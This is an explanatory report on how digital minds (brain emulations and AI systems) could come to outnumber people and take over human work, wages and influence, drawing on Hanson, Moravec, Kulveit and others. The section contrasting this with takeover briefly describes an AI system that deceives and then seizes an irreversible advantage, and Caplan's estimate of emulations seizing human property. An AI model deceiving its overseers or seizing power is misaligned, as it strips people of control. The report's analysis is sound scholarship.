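# The transfer of intellectual and economic influence from humans to digital minds

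## What the transfer of influence means and where the idea comes from

The transfer of influence from people to digital minds is a possible long-run change in which computer systems come to do most of the world's work, direct most of its wealth and produce most of its ideas. The English writer Samuel Butler raised the idea that machines might supplant people in 1863, and futurists and economists have worked out the economics in detail since the 1990s. They describe a gradual and partly voluntary change in which firms, governments and individuals hand over tasks one at a time, usually because the machine is cheaper or better.

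A digital mind is a computer system that can do the work of a mind. Engineers could make one by scanning a particular human brain in enough detail to run a working model of it. This model is called an emulation (an "upload" in older texts, an "em" in some newer ones), and it would start out with that person's memories and habits. Engineers can also build a digital mind from scratch, by programming it or training it on data, and this is what people ordinarily call an AI system. Whether either kind is conscious is an open question, but much of the economics doesn't depend on the answer. An accounting firm that rents a digital mind to check its books is paying for the work, and the human bookkeeper loses the job whether or not the system is conscious.

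In this report, influence can be economic, intellectual or institutional. Economic influence is the power to decide what the economy produces and for whom. People have it as workers, owners and managers, but most ordinarily as shoppers. A household that switches brands of coffee moves a little money, and eventually a little land and labour, toward the brand it prefers. Intellectual influence is the power to set questions, produce and judge knowledge, give advice and shape culture. A family doctor uses it when telling a patient which symptoms to worry about. Institutional influence is the power to steer states, courts, armies and firms. Voters have it by formal right, while tax clerks have it because the state cannot collect taxes without them, and they lose it when a machine can do that work.

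### From robots to gradual disempowerment

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not mean this as a complaint, and a review of his later book *Robot* in The Futurist (1999) quoted him calling intelligent machines "children of our minds". In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) forecast four generations of robots, the last with human-level reasoning by 2030 to 2040, and asked what would happen to money once robots did the work. Robots buy nothing, so firms would lose the sales that wages used to fund, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. But shareholders would still collect dividends, and voters could tax the robot firms and lower the pension age "towards birth". People would keep the vote but lose some of their independent judgement,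 because firms competing for their custom would model human psychology closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers".

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) added that a worker in software form can be copied for the price of the hardware, which changes both population and wages. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a whole society based on such workers, in which the economy doubles every few weeks and ordinary humans live comfortably at its margins.

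Hanson's emulations gain influence by working for less. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argued that digital minds might also have a strong moral claim to resources and votes, because there could be so many of them and because some could be super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being than a human does from the same resources.

Most recently, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human participation. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee mainly because they can do useful work. If AI systems do that work instead, people lose their wages and much of their influence as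 customers, and the loss of influence spreads to politics and culture. This argument does not depend on human-like minds or new moral claims.

### Kinds of loss and kinds of ownership

People could lose influence and still get richer. In a relative loss, their share of wealth or of decisions falls, whatever happens to their standard of living. In an absolute loss, they can no longer secure what they need or protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe both. In the milder, relative case, labour's share of income drifts toward zero while people live well on dividends, redistribution or a basic income. For culture, they compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who make more elaborate traditional art than before and circulate it more widely, but have little influence in the states they live in. In the severe, absolute case, AI systems outbid people for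 land, energy and raw materials, and producers stop making goods that only humans buy.

A relative loss need not become an absolute one. A thousandth of an enormous economy could house and feed everyone very comfortably, but it might not if land and energy prices rise faster than human incomes, or if the people who hold that share cannot defend it. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about whether the relative loss would lead to an absolute one.

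The transfer of economic influence also depends on who receives a digital mind's earnings. An owned digital mind earns for a human or corporate owner, while a self-owning one may keep its earnings, hold property and make contracts. If every digital mind has a human owner, wages can collapse while human wealth grows, and the people who suffer are those with only their labour to sell. Once digital minds own themselves, humans lose wealth as well as wages, and the economy also serves the tastes of digital minds as customers.

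The distinction between the two is less firm than it looks. Moravec pointed out that the law already lets corporations own property and make contracts, and he expected fully automated companies to operate under it. Such a company may have human shareholders but no human who understands what it does. Kulveit and colleagues allow that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". The word "effectively" matters because an owner who approves every recommendation still receives the income but no longer makes the decisions. They expect competition to push firms in this direction, because a firm that checks each choice by hand will be slower than a rival that does not.

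### How this differs from a takeover

Most writing on the dangers of AI concerns a sudden takeover, in which an AI system with goals of its own, perhaps after a period of deception, acts abruptly to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. The gradual transfer can happen without any such plan. A firm replaces its clerks because the software costs less, a ministry does the same, and nobody intends the combined result. Making AI systems do what their designers intend would help a great deal against a hostile system, but Kulveit and colleagues say it is "not sufficient" to prevent the gradual transfer, since perfectly obedient systems can still take over the work that gave people their leverage.

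Any firm or state that owns obedient systems could stop handing influence to them, but if it stopped alone, it would fall behind those that carried on. The owners could therefore halt the transfer only if they can agree to stop together.

The transfer also differs from a concentration of power, in which a few people use AI systems they control to gain at everyone else's expense. In that case, humans still make the decisions, but far fewer people have a say. Owning digital minds makes such concentration easier, because a ruler or company with an obedient workforce needs less cooperation from anyone else. Concentration could also lead to a wider loss of human influence, if those few people come to rely on their systems for judgement as well as labour.

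### Emulations and AI systems in 2026

Hanson's forecasts assume that brain emulations will arrive before human-level AI. After nine years in AI research, he thought that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people face, and that emulation would require much less understanding. Researchers would learn how small units of the brain behave, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the resulting emulation, much as a programmer can port a program to a new machine without knowing how it works. In his 2016 book, Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when the first emulations arrived. In 1993, Moravec had expected AI to come first, because he thought examining a working brain in detail would be very tedious.

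*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. According to the report, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and at the same time, and none of the brain models it rated scores well on all ten of its measures. Work on mice and humans is still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

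The largest brain map so far appeared in September 2026, after a decade of work. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and they say that modelling it "remains out of reach". A map also shows only the wiring, so turning it into a running model would take further work.

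The best-known attempt to do so also used a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds sensory signals to the neurons, reads the activity of a few output cells and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". The simulation largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones, and Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each output cell moves the body.

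When social media posts called this an upload, the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the body model already contains routines for walking and grooming, so even random signals could produce fly-like behaviour. A real test would compare the activity inside the model with that inside a living fly. The objection is a good one, and Eon had already conceded part of it. Similarly, the neuroscientist Bing Brunton says in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, can capture fly behaviour "really well" even when the model is not biologically realistic.

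Brain emulation researchers lack good experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, at rest, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and the 2025 summary projects about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost some $86 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

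AI systems are already contributing to work toward brain emulation. Two days after the male fly map came out, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, was using it to fly a virtual insect around the video game Minecraft, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as his only helper, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Smith had not yet released the code, and a fly that flies convincingly in a game proves no more about emulation than Eon's did. It is better evidence of what AI can do, because Eon credits five people with its fly, while one student with an AI system built something of the same general kind in a couple of days. AI also traces the neurons in the brain scans that researchers use to make the maps. If human emulations ever arrive, AI systems will probably have done much of the work.

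AI came before emulations, which affects who owns the early digital minds. An emulation would begin as a copy of a person, with that person's wishes and a fair claim to that person's rights, whereas an AI system begins as a company's product. Hanson noted this difference in 1994, writing that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, in which case there would be hardly any point in working. Emulations would also be hard to redesign because nobody understands the brain well enough to rearrange one, but developers can retrain an AI system or replace it with a new version.

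### Which of Hanson's arguments carry over

Some of Hanson's conclusions need only a capable worker that is cheap to copy. Others depend on the worker having been a human being.

| Hanson's argument | What it needs | Does it apply to AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall toward running cost, the hardware and energy that keep one digital mind working | Cheap copying | Yes, and an owned system does not have to accept the wage |
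| Training one worker trains any number | Cheap copying | Yes |
| Numbers grow as fast as factories can build the hardware | Cheap copying and money to pay for it | Yes |
| Total wealth rises as wages fall, so people should own more than their ability to work | Cheap copying and secure property | Yes; Hanson gives the same advice in case AI comes first |
| A copy borrows to buy its own hardware if it expects a life worth living | Human judgement and the right to make contracts | Only to self-owning systems that care about their own existence |
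| Copies of one person form a clan that shares its finances and legal liability | Human trust and loyalty | Unclear |
| Minds grow inflexible and retire after a few centuries of experience | Brains that age as ours do | No obvious reason to expect it |
| Typical workers are driven, religious and married | Human personality | No |

It is less clear how well his argument about values applies to AI systems. Hanson expected competition to select, very quickly, for emulations that value life even when it is hard, because the few people willing to work for the lowest wages would be copied most. Some selection should act on AI systems too. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and to give their hardware to more productive ones. But Hanson's selection starts from the range of human temperaments, and AI developers are not limited to that range. Moravec, for example,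 thought that a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role" of servant.

The same difficulty affects Hanson's case for peace. He argued that short people do not rise up against tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall, so the safest policy is to let emulations live and trade among everyone else. A footnote extends the point to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt". We cannot tell from human history how far friendship would restrain such a system. Hanson also wrote that once human-level AI arrives at a competitive cost, the era of uploads is over, and it is "particularly hard to project beyond this point".

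## How digital minds could come to outnumber people

Digital minds could outnumber people because copying one takes far less time and money than raising a child. Parents in the United States spend between $216,000 and $252,000 on a child over 18 years, and the child usually needs two or three decades before doing productive work. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) compares these figures with the cost of copying a digital mind, which is only that of the hardware to run it. Food and medicine limit the human population, while the number of digital minds is limited by hardware, which can be manufactured much faster than children grow up.

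### Advantages over human workers

A copy starts with everything the original knew. Sotala adds that if engineers can separate a skill from the rest of a mind, one mind can learn it and pass it to all the others. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on Cold Takes, describes a more wasteful method in which a digital person makes hundreds of temporary copies, each tries a different way of gaining a skill, and only the most successful one becomes the model for further copies.

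Speed is another advantage. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of working time a year, and Karnofsky thinks speed-ups of thousands or even millions of times may be possible. But recent gains in computing power have come mostly from doing more operations in parallel, which can speed up a single mind only to a limited extent. By Amdahl's law, if n processors can split a fraction f of a job between them, the job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. If they can split 90% of it, a thousand processors make the job only about ten times as fast. The same processors could run a thousand separate minds, if each is powerful enough for one, so this kind of hardware is better suited to running more minds than to running faster ones.

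Running cost is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much computation a mind needs. Sotala quotes a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a second for an emulation, and one estimate of 10¹⁴ for an AI system, which need not imitate a brain in detail. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, takes 10¹⁵ as enough to match a human brain's abilities. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about twice that many, so it could in principle run two such minds. It draws 700 watts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. An emulation at the bottom of Sotala's range would need 500 of these chips and $70 of electricity an hour, and one at the top would need five billion chips. The chips and cooling cost extra. AI workers could therefore be very cheap while an emulation costs more than the person it copies.

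Employers could also save a copy of a digital worker when it is rested and keen, delete the working copy when it tires, and start again from the saved one. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander gives the example of an emulated surgeon who performs five operations a day and only ever needs one night's sleep. This method suits work that can be finished within a day. In many other jobs, as Hanson replied to a commenter on Econlib, workers improve over time by learning about their customers, tools and suppliers. An AI developer can also replace every copy of an old version at once.

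Finally, an employer could copy a whole team that works well together, which Hanson calls a "team family". Large human groups often fail at shared tasks because each member can leave the effort to others. Sotala thinks this problem could be avoided by copies who share a goal and do not much mind being deleted as long as other copies survive. It is far from certain that copies of a person would feel that way. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also thought copies who all think alike would do worse in creative work.

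### Hanson's contract lawyer

Cheap copying doesn't produce a large population unless somebody wants the copies and pays for them. Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while the original kept her spouse, job and paintings. She might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

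Hanson then takes away the benefactor. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, pay back the loan and still be glad to exist. The lawyer therefore has reason to make another copy whenever

*expected wage ≥ running cost + loan repayments + the least the copy would accept on top.*

Suppose, for illustration, that a copy costs $2,000 a year to run and $5,000 a year in repayments, and wants another $1,000 for itself. Any wage above $8,000 then justifies one more copy. If contract lawyers start out earning $150,000, she keeps copying herself, and the growing supply of lawyers pushes the wage down to about $8,000. A rival who wants $4,000 for herself stops copying at $11,000. Most contract lawyers are then copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs even though there are far more lawyers than before.

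Even if most emulated lawyers find the idea of copying themselves repellent, a few willing ones can fill the profession, provided there are too many of them to agree to hold wages up. Trades with no emulated expert fill more slowly, because a copy must first learn the job and earn back the cost of learning it. Hanson allowed that in such trades a family of copies might behave like a software company, limiting its numbers and charging well above running cost to recover its training costs. He also expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack good bodies.

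For an owned AI system the condition is simpler: the owner makes another copy whenever its earnings cover the hardware and electricity.

### Which minds get copied

Copying also changes which values are common. Among people this happens slowly. Hanson's example is the Hutterites, a US religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century and is still a tiny minority. An emulation passes on its values much more reliably than a parent does, and a new generation takes far less time. Investors would speed up the change by lending to the emulations most likely to repay, which are the capable ones willing to work for low wages.

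Hanson expected this to lead, in the long run, to a population made up mainly of minds whose choices bring the best financial return to their own line of copies. Minds reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of wealth and population. Those that copy themselves for company would be numerous for a while and then fall behind, because they spend money on copies that don't earn it back. The most successful minds would take leisure only where it makes them more productive. They would also accept gambles in which a new copy will probably fail and face deletion, because they would regard deletion as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Nick Bostrom, among others, fears that such competition would remove much of what people value.

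The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks the selection would go much further. In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, he asked why employers who can pick anyone would not copy the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson bases his predictions about emulations on how people behave, and Caplan thinks those predictions fail if the people copied are so unusual. He also expects owners to treat emulations as slaves. In a second Econlib post (2016), he argued that threats often backfired on human slaves because owners could not tell what each slave was capable of. The owner of an emulation, he wrote, could find out by testing a few dozen copies.

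Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have varied widely in how hard they work and how readily they obey while remaining recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week. He thought emulations would most resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that threatening such people with pain does not make them work better. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or die against their will. The two men also tried auditing five random pages of the book. Caplan judged them 80% wrong, while Hanson, using Caplan's own list of faults, put the figure at 63%.

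Caplan is right that research on motivating workers mostly concerns people who can quit. But his main evidence that terror gets good results from skilled workers is one case, Stalin's nuclear scientists. His picture of docile workers seems more accurate than Hanson's for AI systems, which need not have a human temperament. The dispute makes little difference to how many digital minds there would be, because an owner can copy a docile mind at least as fast as a willing lawyer can copy herself.

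Whether emulations are docile makes more difference to human safety. Caplan thought docile minds would pose no serious threat, but human-like ones would, because fast emulations might live through about 100 generations in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be about 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" of peace and could say little about what would follow the year or two his book covers. Caplan treats each generation's risk as independent. If the same laws and friendships restrain every generation, the total risk could be much lower.

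### How fast the numbers could grow

How soon digital minds could outnumber people depends much more on their doubling time than on their starting number. If one million digital minds doubled in number every six months, there would be 8.2 billion after 13 doublings, or six and a half years. Starting with only a thousand would add ten doublings, or five years.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 13 doublings |
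|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Hanson's estimate for an economy of emulations | 13 months |
| 6 months | The illustration | 6.5 years |
| 10 months | Recent growth in Nvidia's capacity to supply leading AI chips, quoted by Shiller | Nearly 11 years |
| 2.5 years | Recent growth in the power of AI chips, quoted by Shiller | 32.5 years |
| 15 years | Today's world economy, according to Slate Star Codex | 195 years |

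Hanson gave two arguments that an economy of digital minds could double in about a month. First, some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If they could make the other half as quickly, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. Second, the economy's growth rate has jumped more than fiftyfold twice before, with farming and then with industry, and a third jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

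Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning laws, scarce materials and a shortage of good sites would slow growth, and that if emulations were bad at even one crucial task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He put the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if emulations arrive, and wrote in an Econlib summary that the world economy will never double in a year. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that faster change meets more obstacles at once.

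Caplan is right that two earlier jumps are thin evidence for a third. But he doesn't estimate how much any of his bottlenecks would slow growth, so his one-in-a-million figure is mostly a measure of how surprised he would be. In any case, digital minds can for a time multiply faster than the economy grows by taking a larger share of it. Chip supply has recently grown this way, doubling every ten months while the economy takes about fifteen years to double.

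A shortage of chips could still extend the six and a half years. Shiller estimates that the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025 can perform roughly 10²² operations a second, enough to run about ten million minds if each needs 10¹⁵. At that rate, making enough chips for eight billion minds would take 800 years. The number of factories would have to grow along with the number of minds, and Karnofsky thinks digital people could make this happen by designing the chips and directing robots to do the mining and manufacturing.

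Energy is a tighter limit in the short run. With 2025 chips, 1% of the world's electricity would support about 10²³ operations a second, enough for a hundred million minds. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the share stayed at 1% and electricity supply did not grow, the number of minds it could support would take 13 years to reach eight billion, twice as long as in the illustration. Shiller expects the share to rise if AI is profitable enough, since 1% of world electricity costs less than $100 billion a year.

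Demand is the hardest limit to estimate. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's review, asked what the emulations would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and communications. That answer applies to minds that spend their own wages. Owners who keep the emulations' earnings must find other buyers, and if the product is companionship, the number of people who want it limits demand.

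### Estimates up to 2050

Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made the most detailed forecast so far. He counts an AI system as a digital mind if it has enough of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate a physical or digital environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. The system need not be conscious. A system that did a lawyer's whole job without lasting goals or a stable personality would probably not count, so the forecast may leave out many of the systems that replace human workers.

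He estimated the number of digital minds in two ways. First, he went through possible uses, from virtual friends and tutors to employees and military drones, and estimated when a workable product might appear for each and how many customers would adopt it. Second, he took the total capacity of the world's AI chips, multiplied it by the share that might go to digital minds, and divided by the computation each mind needs.

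| Year | By use, median | By use, mean | By use, high | By chips, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

On the median estimate, people still outnumber digital minds in 2050. The mean passes eight billion in about 2045, but a few unlikely scenarios with enormous populations account for much of that figure. The high column assumes that every use booms at once. Shiller puts the 2050 population in the hundreds of millions in his abstract but in the billions in his executive summary. The inputs date from 2025, and AI agents have improved quickly since then, so the 2030 median in particular may be too low.

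In Shiller's median estimates, the largest groups of digital minds serve social uses, chiefly as virtual friends, personal assistants and characters in games. In the mean estimates, the largest groups are employees, researchers and "simulants", which live out their lives inside simulated worlds. People want a limited number of friends, but there is no obvious limit to how much research a company might buy. The median estimates include few employees or researchers because Shiller thinks there is a good chance that AI will do this work without much personality or agency.

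The chip estimate in the table assumes that digital minds use 0.01% of capacity and that each needs no more computation than Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. If each needed as much as a human brain, the same chips in 2050 would run about three million minds rather than 2.3 billion. Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit, partly because strong demand would bring in more investment. This is convincing for simple companions, but running billions of workers that each need as much computation as a human brain would take a far larger share of the world's chips.

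### Counting minds

These totals also depend on what counts as one mind. A single model on one cluster of chips might supply the conversation for a hundred virtual friends. That could count as one mind, because there is one model, or as a hundred, because each user has a friend with its own name and memories. Counting chips or computation would give other figures. In some systems a small model drafts an answer and a larger one checks it, so even a single reply comes from two models. Shiller counts relationships and roles as the user sees them, which gives a hundred for the virtual friends. He chose this method mainly because it makes estimates easier, and he does not claim that it settles how many beings there are, which would matter a great deal if digital minds ever had votes.

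The number of digital minds is also a poor guide to their influence. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, while a virtual researcher works without a break at ten times human speed. One researcher therefore does as many hours of thinking as about 280 friends.

Emulations would be just as awkward to count. If an employer made a thousand copies of one each morning and deleted them at night, the count would depend on the time of day. Alexander gives the example of an emulation that retires on savings of $10. At 1% interest, it would earn ten cents a year. If its hardware rents for $100 a year at normal speed, ten cents would pay for a thousandth of that speed, and the emulation would experience about one week every twenty years. A million such retirees would do as much thinking in a year as a thousand emulations running at normal speed.

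## What happens to human wages

A digital mind can raise a person's wage or lower it, depending on whether it does that person's job or a different one. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as cheap flour does for bakers, and substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable. The same machine is often a substitute for some workers and a complement to others. Accounting software replaces a bookkeeper but helps the sales staff, who get their figures sooner.

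Whether machines mainly complement or replace workers can change over time. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) compares workers to horses, which gained work from carriages and then lost it to cars. Economists have known since David Ricardo wrote about machinery in 1821 that machines able to replace workers directly could dramatically affect wages. Since then, machines have mostly complemented workers, and wages have risen. The models below cover the case in which digital minds can do every job.

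### The simplest model

Suppose an economy has capital K (buildings, vehicles and machinery), H human workers and D digital workers who are just as able. A standard formula for its output Y is

*Y = A·Kᵃ·(H + D)¹⁻ᵃ*

where A measures technology and a is the share of income that goes to capital. People and digital minds appear only as a sum, so they are perfect substitutes for each other, while capital complements both. In a competitive market, firms keep hiring until one more worker would add only as much output as the wage costs. The wage therefore equals the extra output from one more worker, which is the derivative of Y with respect to H:

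*wage = (1 − a)·A·Kᵃ·(H + D)⁻ᵃ*

More digital workers lower this wage, and more capital or better technology raises it. Multiplying the wage by H and dividing by Y gives the human labour share:

*human labour share = (1 − a)·H/(H + D)*

Capital and technology drop out of this formula, so the share depends only on a and on how much of the workforce is human.

In the table, a is 0.4, so workers receive 60% of income. The number of digital workers rises until they outnumber people nine to one. Wages and output both start at 100.

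| Digital workers per person | Wage, capital fixed | Output, capital fixed | Wage, capital grows in step | Output, capital grows in step | Human labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| 1 | 76 | 152 | 100 | 200 | 30% |
| 3 | 57 | 230 | 100 | 400 | 15% |
| 9 | 40 | 398 | 100 | 1,000 | 6% |

With capital fixed, ten workers share the equipment that one used to have, and the wage falls by about 60%. Someone who earned $50,000 now earns about $20,000, while the economy produces four times as much. If capital also grows tenfold, each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage recovers fully. Human labour receives 6% of total income either way. Nobody loses a job in this model, so steady employment would not show that people were keeping their economic influence.

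The recovery depends on something holding the number of digital workers at nine per person. No employer will pay a person more than a digital mind costs for the same work. If that cost is $5,000 a year, owners will keep adding digital workers until the wage has fallen from $50,000 to $5,000. With capital fixed, the wage reaches that level when the workforce is 316 times its original size, and the human labour share falls to about 0.2%. With ten times the capital, owners add digital workers until the workforce is 3,162 times its original size, so the wage still falls to $5,000 and the human labour share falls to about 0.02%.

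### Wages that follow the price of computers

Hanson's model works much like this one, with the cost of a digital worker falling over time. He distinguishes ordinary computers, which help people work, from machines intelligent enough to replace them, and he assumes that computer prices halve every two years. At first an intelligent machine costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines become worth building, investors add them until each earns only enough to repay its cost. From then on wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years and dropping about 97% in a decade.

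Economic growth speeds up at the same time, from 4.3% a year to 45%, because adding workers no longer requires waiting for children to grow up. Hanson considered these figures conservative, since he assumed that faster growth would not speed up technological progress.

In a more realistic version, people have a bigger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others, and computers take over the jobs one by one. Wages rise for a long time before they fall. Computers could still take over quickly. If the human advantage is three times as large in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one, and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to three-quarters in four years. Hanson's wage forecast depends on his forecast of computer prices, so if those prices fall more slowly than he expects, wages will too.

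### Wages that collapse before full automation

Wages could also rise until most work is automated and then drop suddenly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task people can. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. As computing power grows, machines take over harder and harder tasks, and people move to the ones that remain.

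Automation helps workers at first, because machines do the automated tasks cheaply, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But each step of automation also crowds the same number of people into fewer tasks and spreads capital over more tasks. Eventually labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and the wage drops to what a machine earns for the same work.

The drop in wages comes when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is human labour, measured so that a unit of each does the same amount of work. An economy with ten times as much capital as labour reaches that point when 91% of tasks are automated. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations of such an economy, total wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that wages will not fall later.

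They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

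Wages recover in the last scenario because investment eventually makes capital so plentiful that the remaining human tasks are scarce again. In the two AGI scenarios no human tasks remain, so no amount of saving restores the wage. The economy then grows by 18% a year, but that figure follows almost directly from the assumption that a fully automated economy produces half the value of its capital stock every year.

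Wages could still recover if machines also do research. In Korinek and Suh's model, this raises productivity fast enough to lift wages again after the collapse, although labour's share of output keeps shrinking.

### Wages tied to the value of computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at the long run, when AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. A worker who does a job frees the computing power that a machine would have needed for it. The wage settles at the value of that computing power, so it never reaches zero. It also stops rising with the economy. Total output becomes

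*output = value of one unit of computing power × (all computing power + what it would take to replace every worker)*

The first term in the brackets grows without limit, while the second can grow only if the population does, so the labour share tends to zero.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of the timing. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all of today's computers combined perform about 10²¹. If the lower figure for the brain is right, today's computers match 100,000 brains, and computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold to equal all human brains and push the labour share below half. If it doubled every ten months, as the supply of AI chips has recently done, that would take about 14 years.

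His most hopeful result is that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as they used to, they would produce enough to earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than their pay outside, somebody could profit by setting up such a zone, so in a competitive economy their total pay outside must be at least as high. Individual workers can still lose, and a worker may take a sudden pay cut when AI learns to do their last remaining task.

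The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land and machinery, and they would have to outbid digital workers for both. This competition is why the wage can fall by 60% in the simplest model. Restrepo adds that even then, wages and the income from those other resources would rise combined. The worked example supports this, since human wages plus the income from capital rise by 83% when capital is fixed.

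### Comparative advantage

Many economists argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example, suppose a person can draft one contract or answer four letters in an hour, while a digital mind can draft 100 contracts or answer 40 letters. In the time each takes to answer one letter, the person could draft a quarter of a contract and the digital mind could draft two and a half. So the person should answer the letters and the digital mind should draft the contracts.

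But the digital mind still answers ten times as many letters per hour as the person, so nobody will pay the person more than a tenth of the digital mind's hourly cost. If the digital mind costs $2 an hour, the person earns at most 20 cents. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but the gain may be too small to buy food.

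If digital minds are scarce and others will pay $500 for an hour of one, a person can earn up to $50 for work that would take a digital mind six minutes. Comparative advantage therefore protects the level of wages only while computing power is scarce, and it does not protect labour's share of income. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods and sets their relative price, and AI would be the larger partner.

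### Customers who want a human

People could keep a large part of their income if customers value having a person provide the service as well as the service itself. Hanson allowed for this. If work that only people can do still earns 5% of total output, human wages rise with the economy even after machines have taken every other job. Once the economy is 12 times its original size, 5% of it pays as much as 60% did before. The economy grows more slowly in this case, doubling every 27 months instead of every 18.

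Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything. But they add that these jobs might not last. If AI judges prove clearly fairer, leaving cases to human judges may become hard to defend, and a good enough robot priest might pass for a person.

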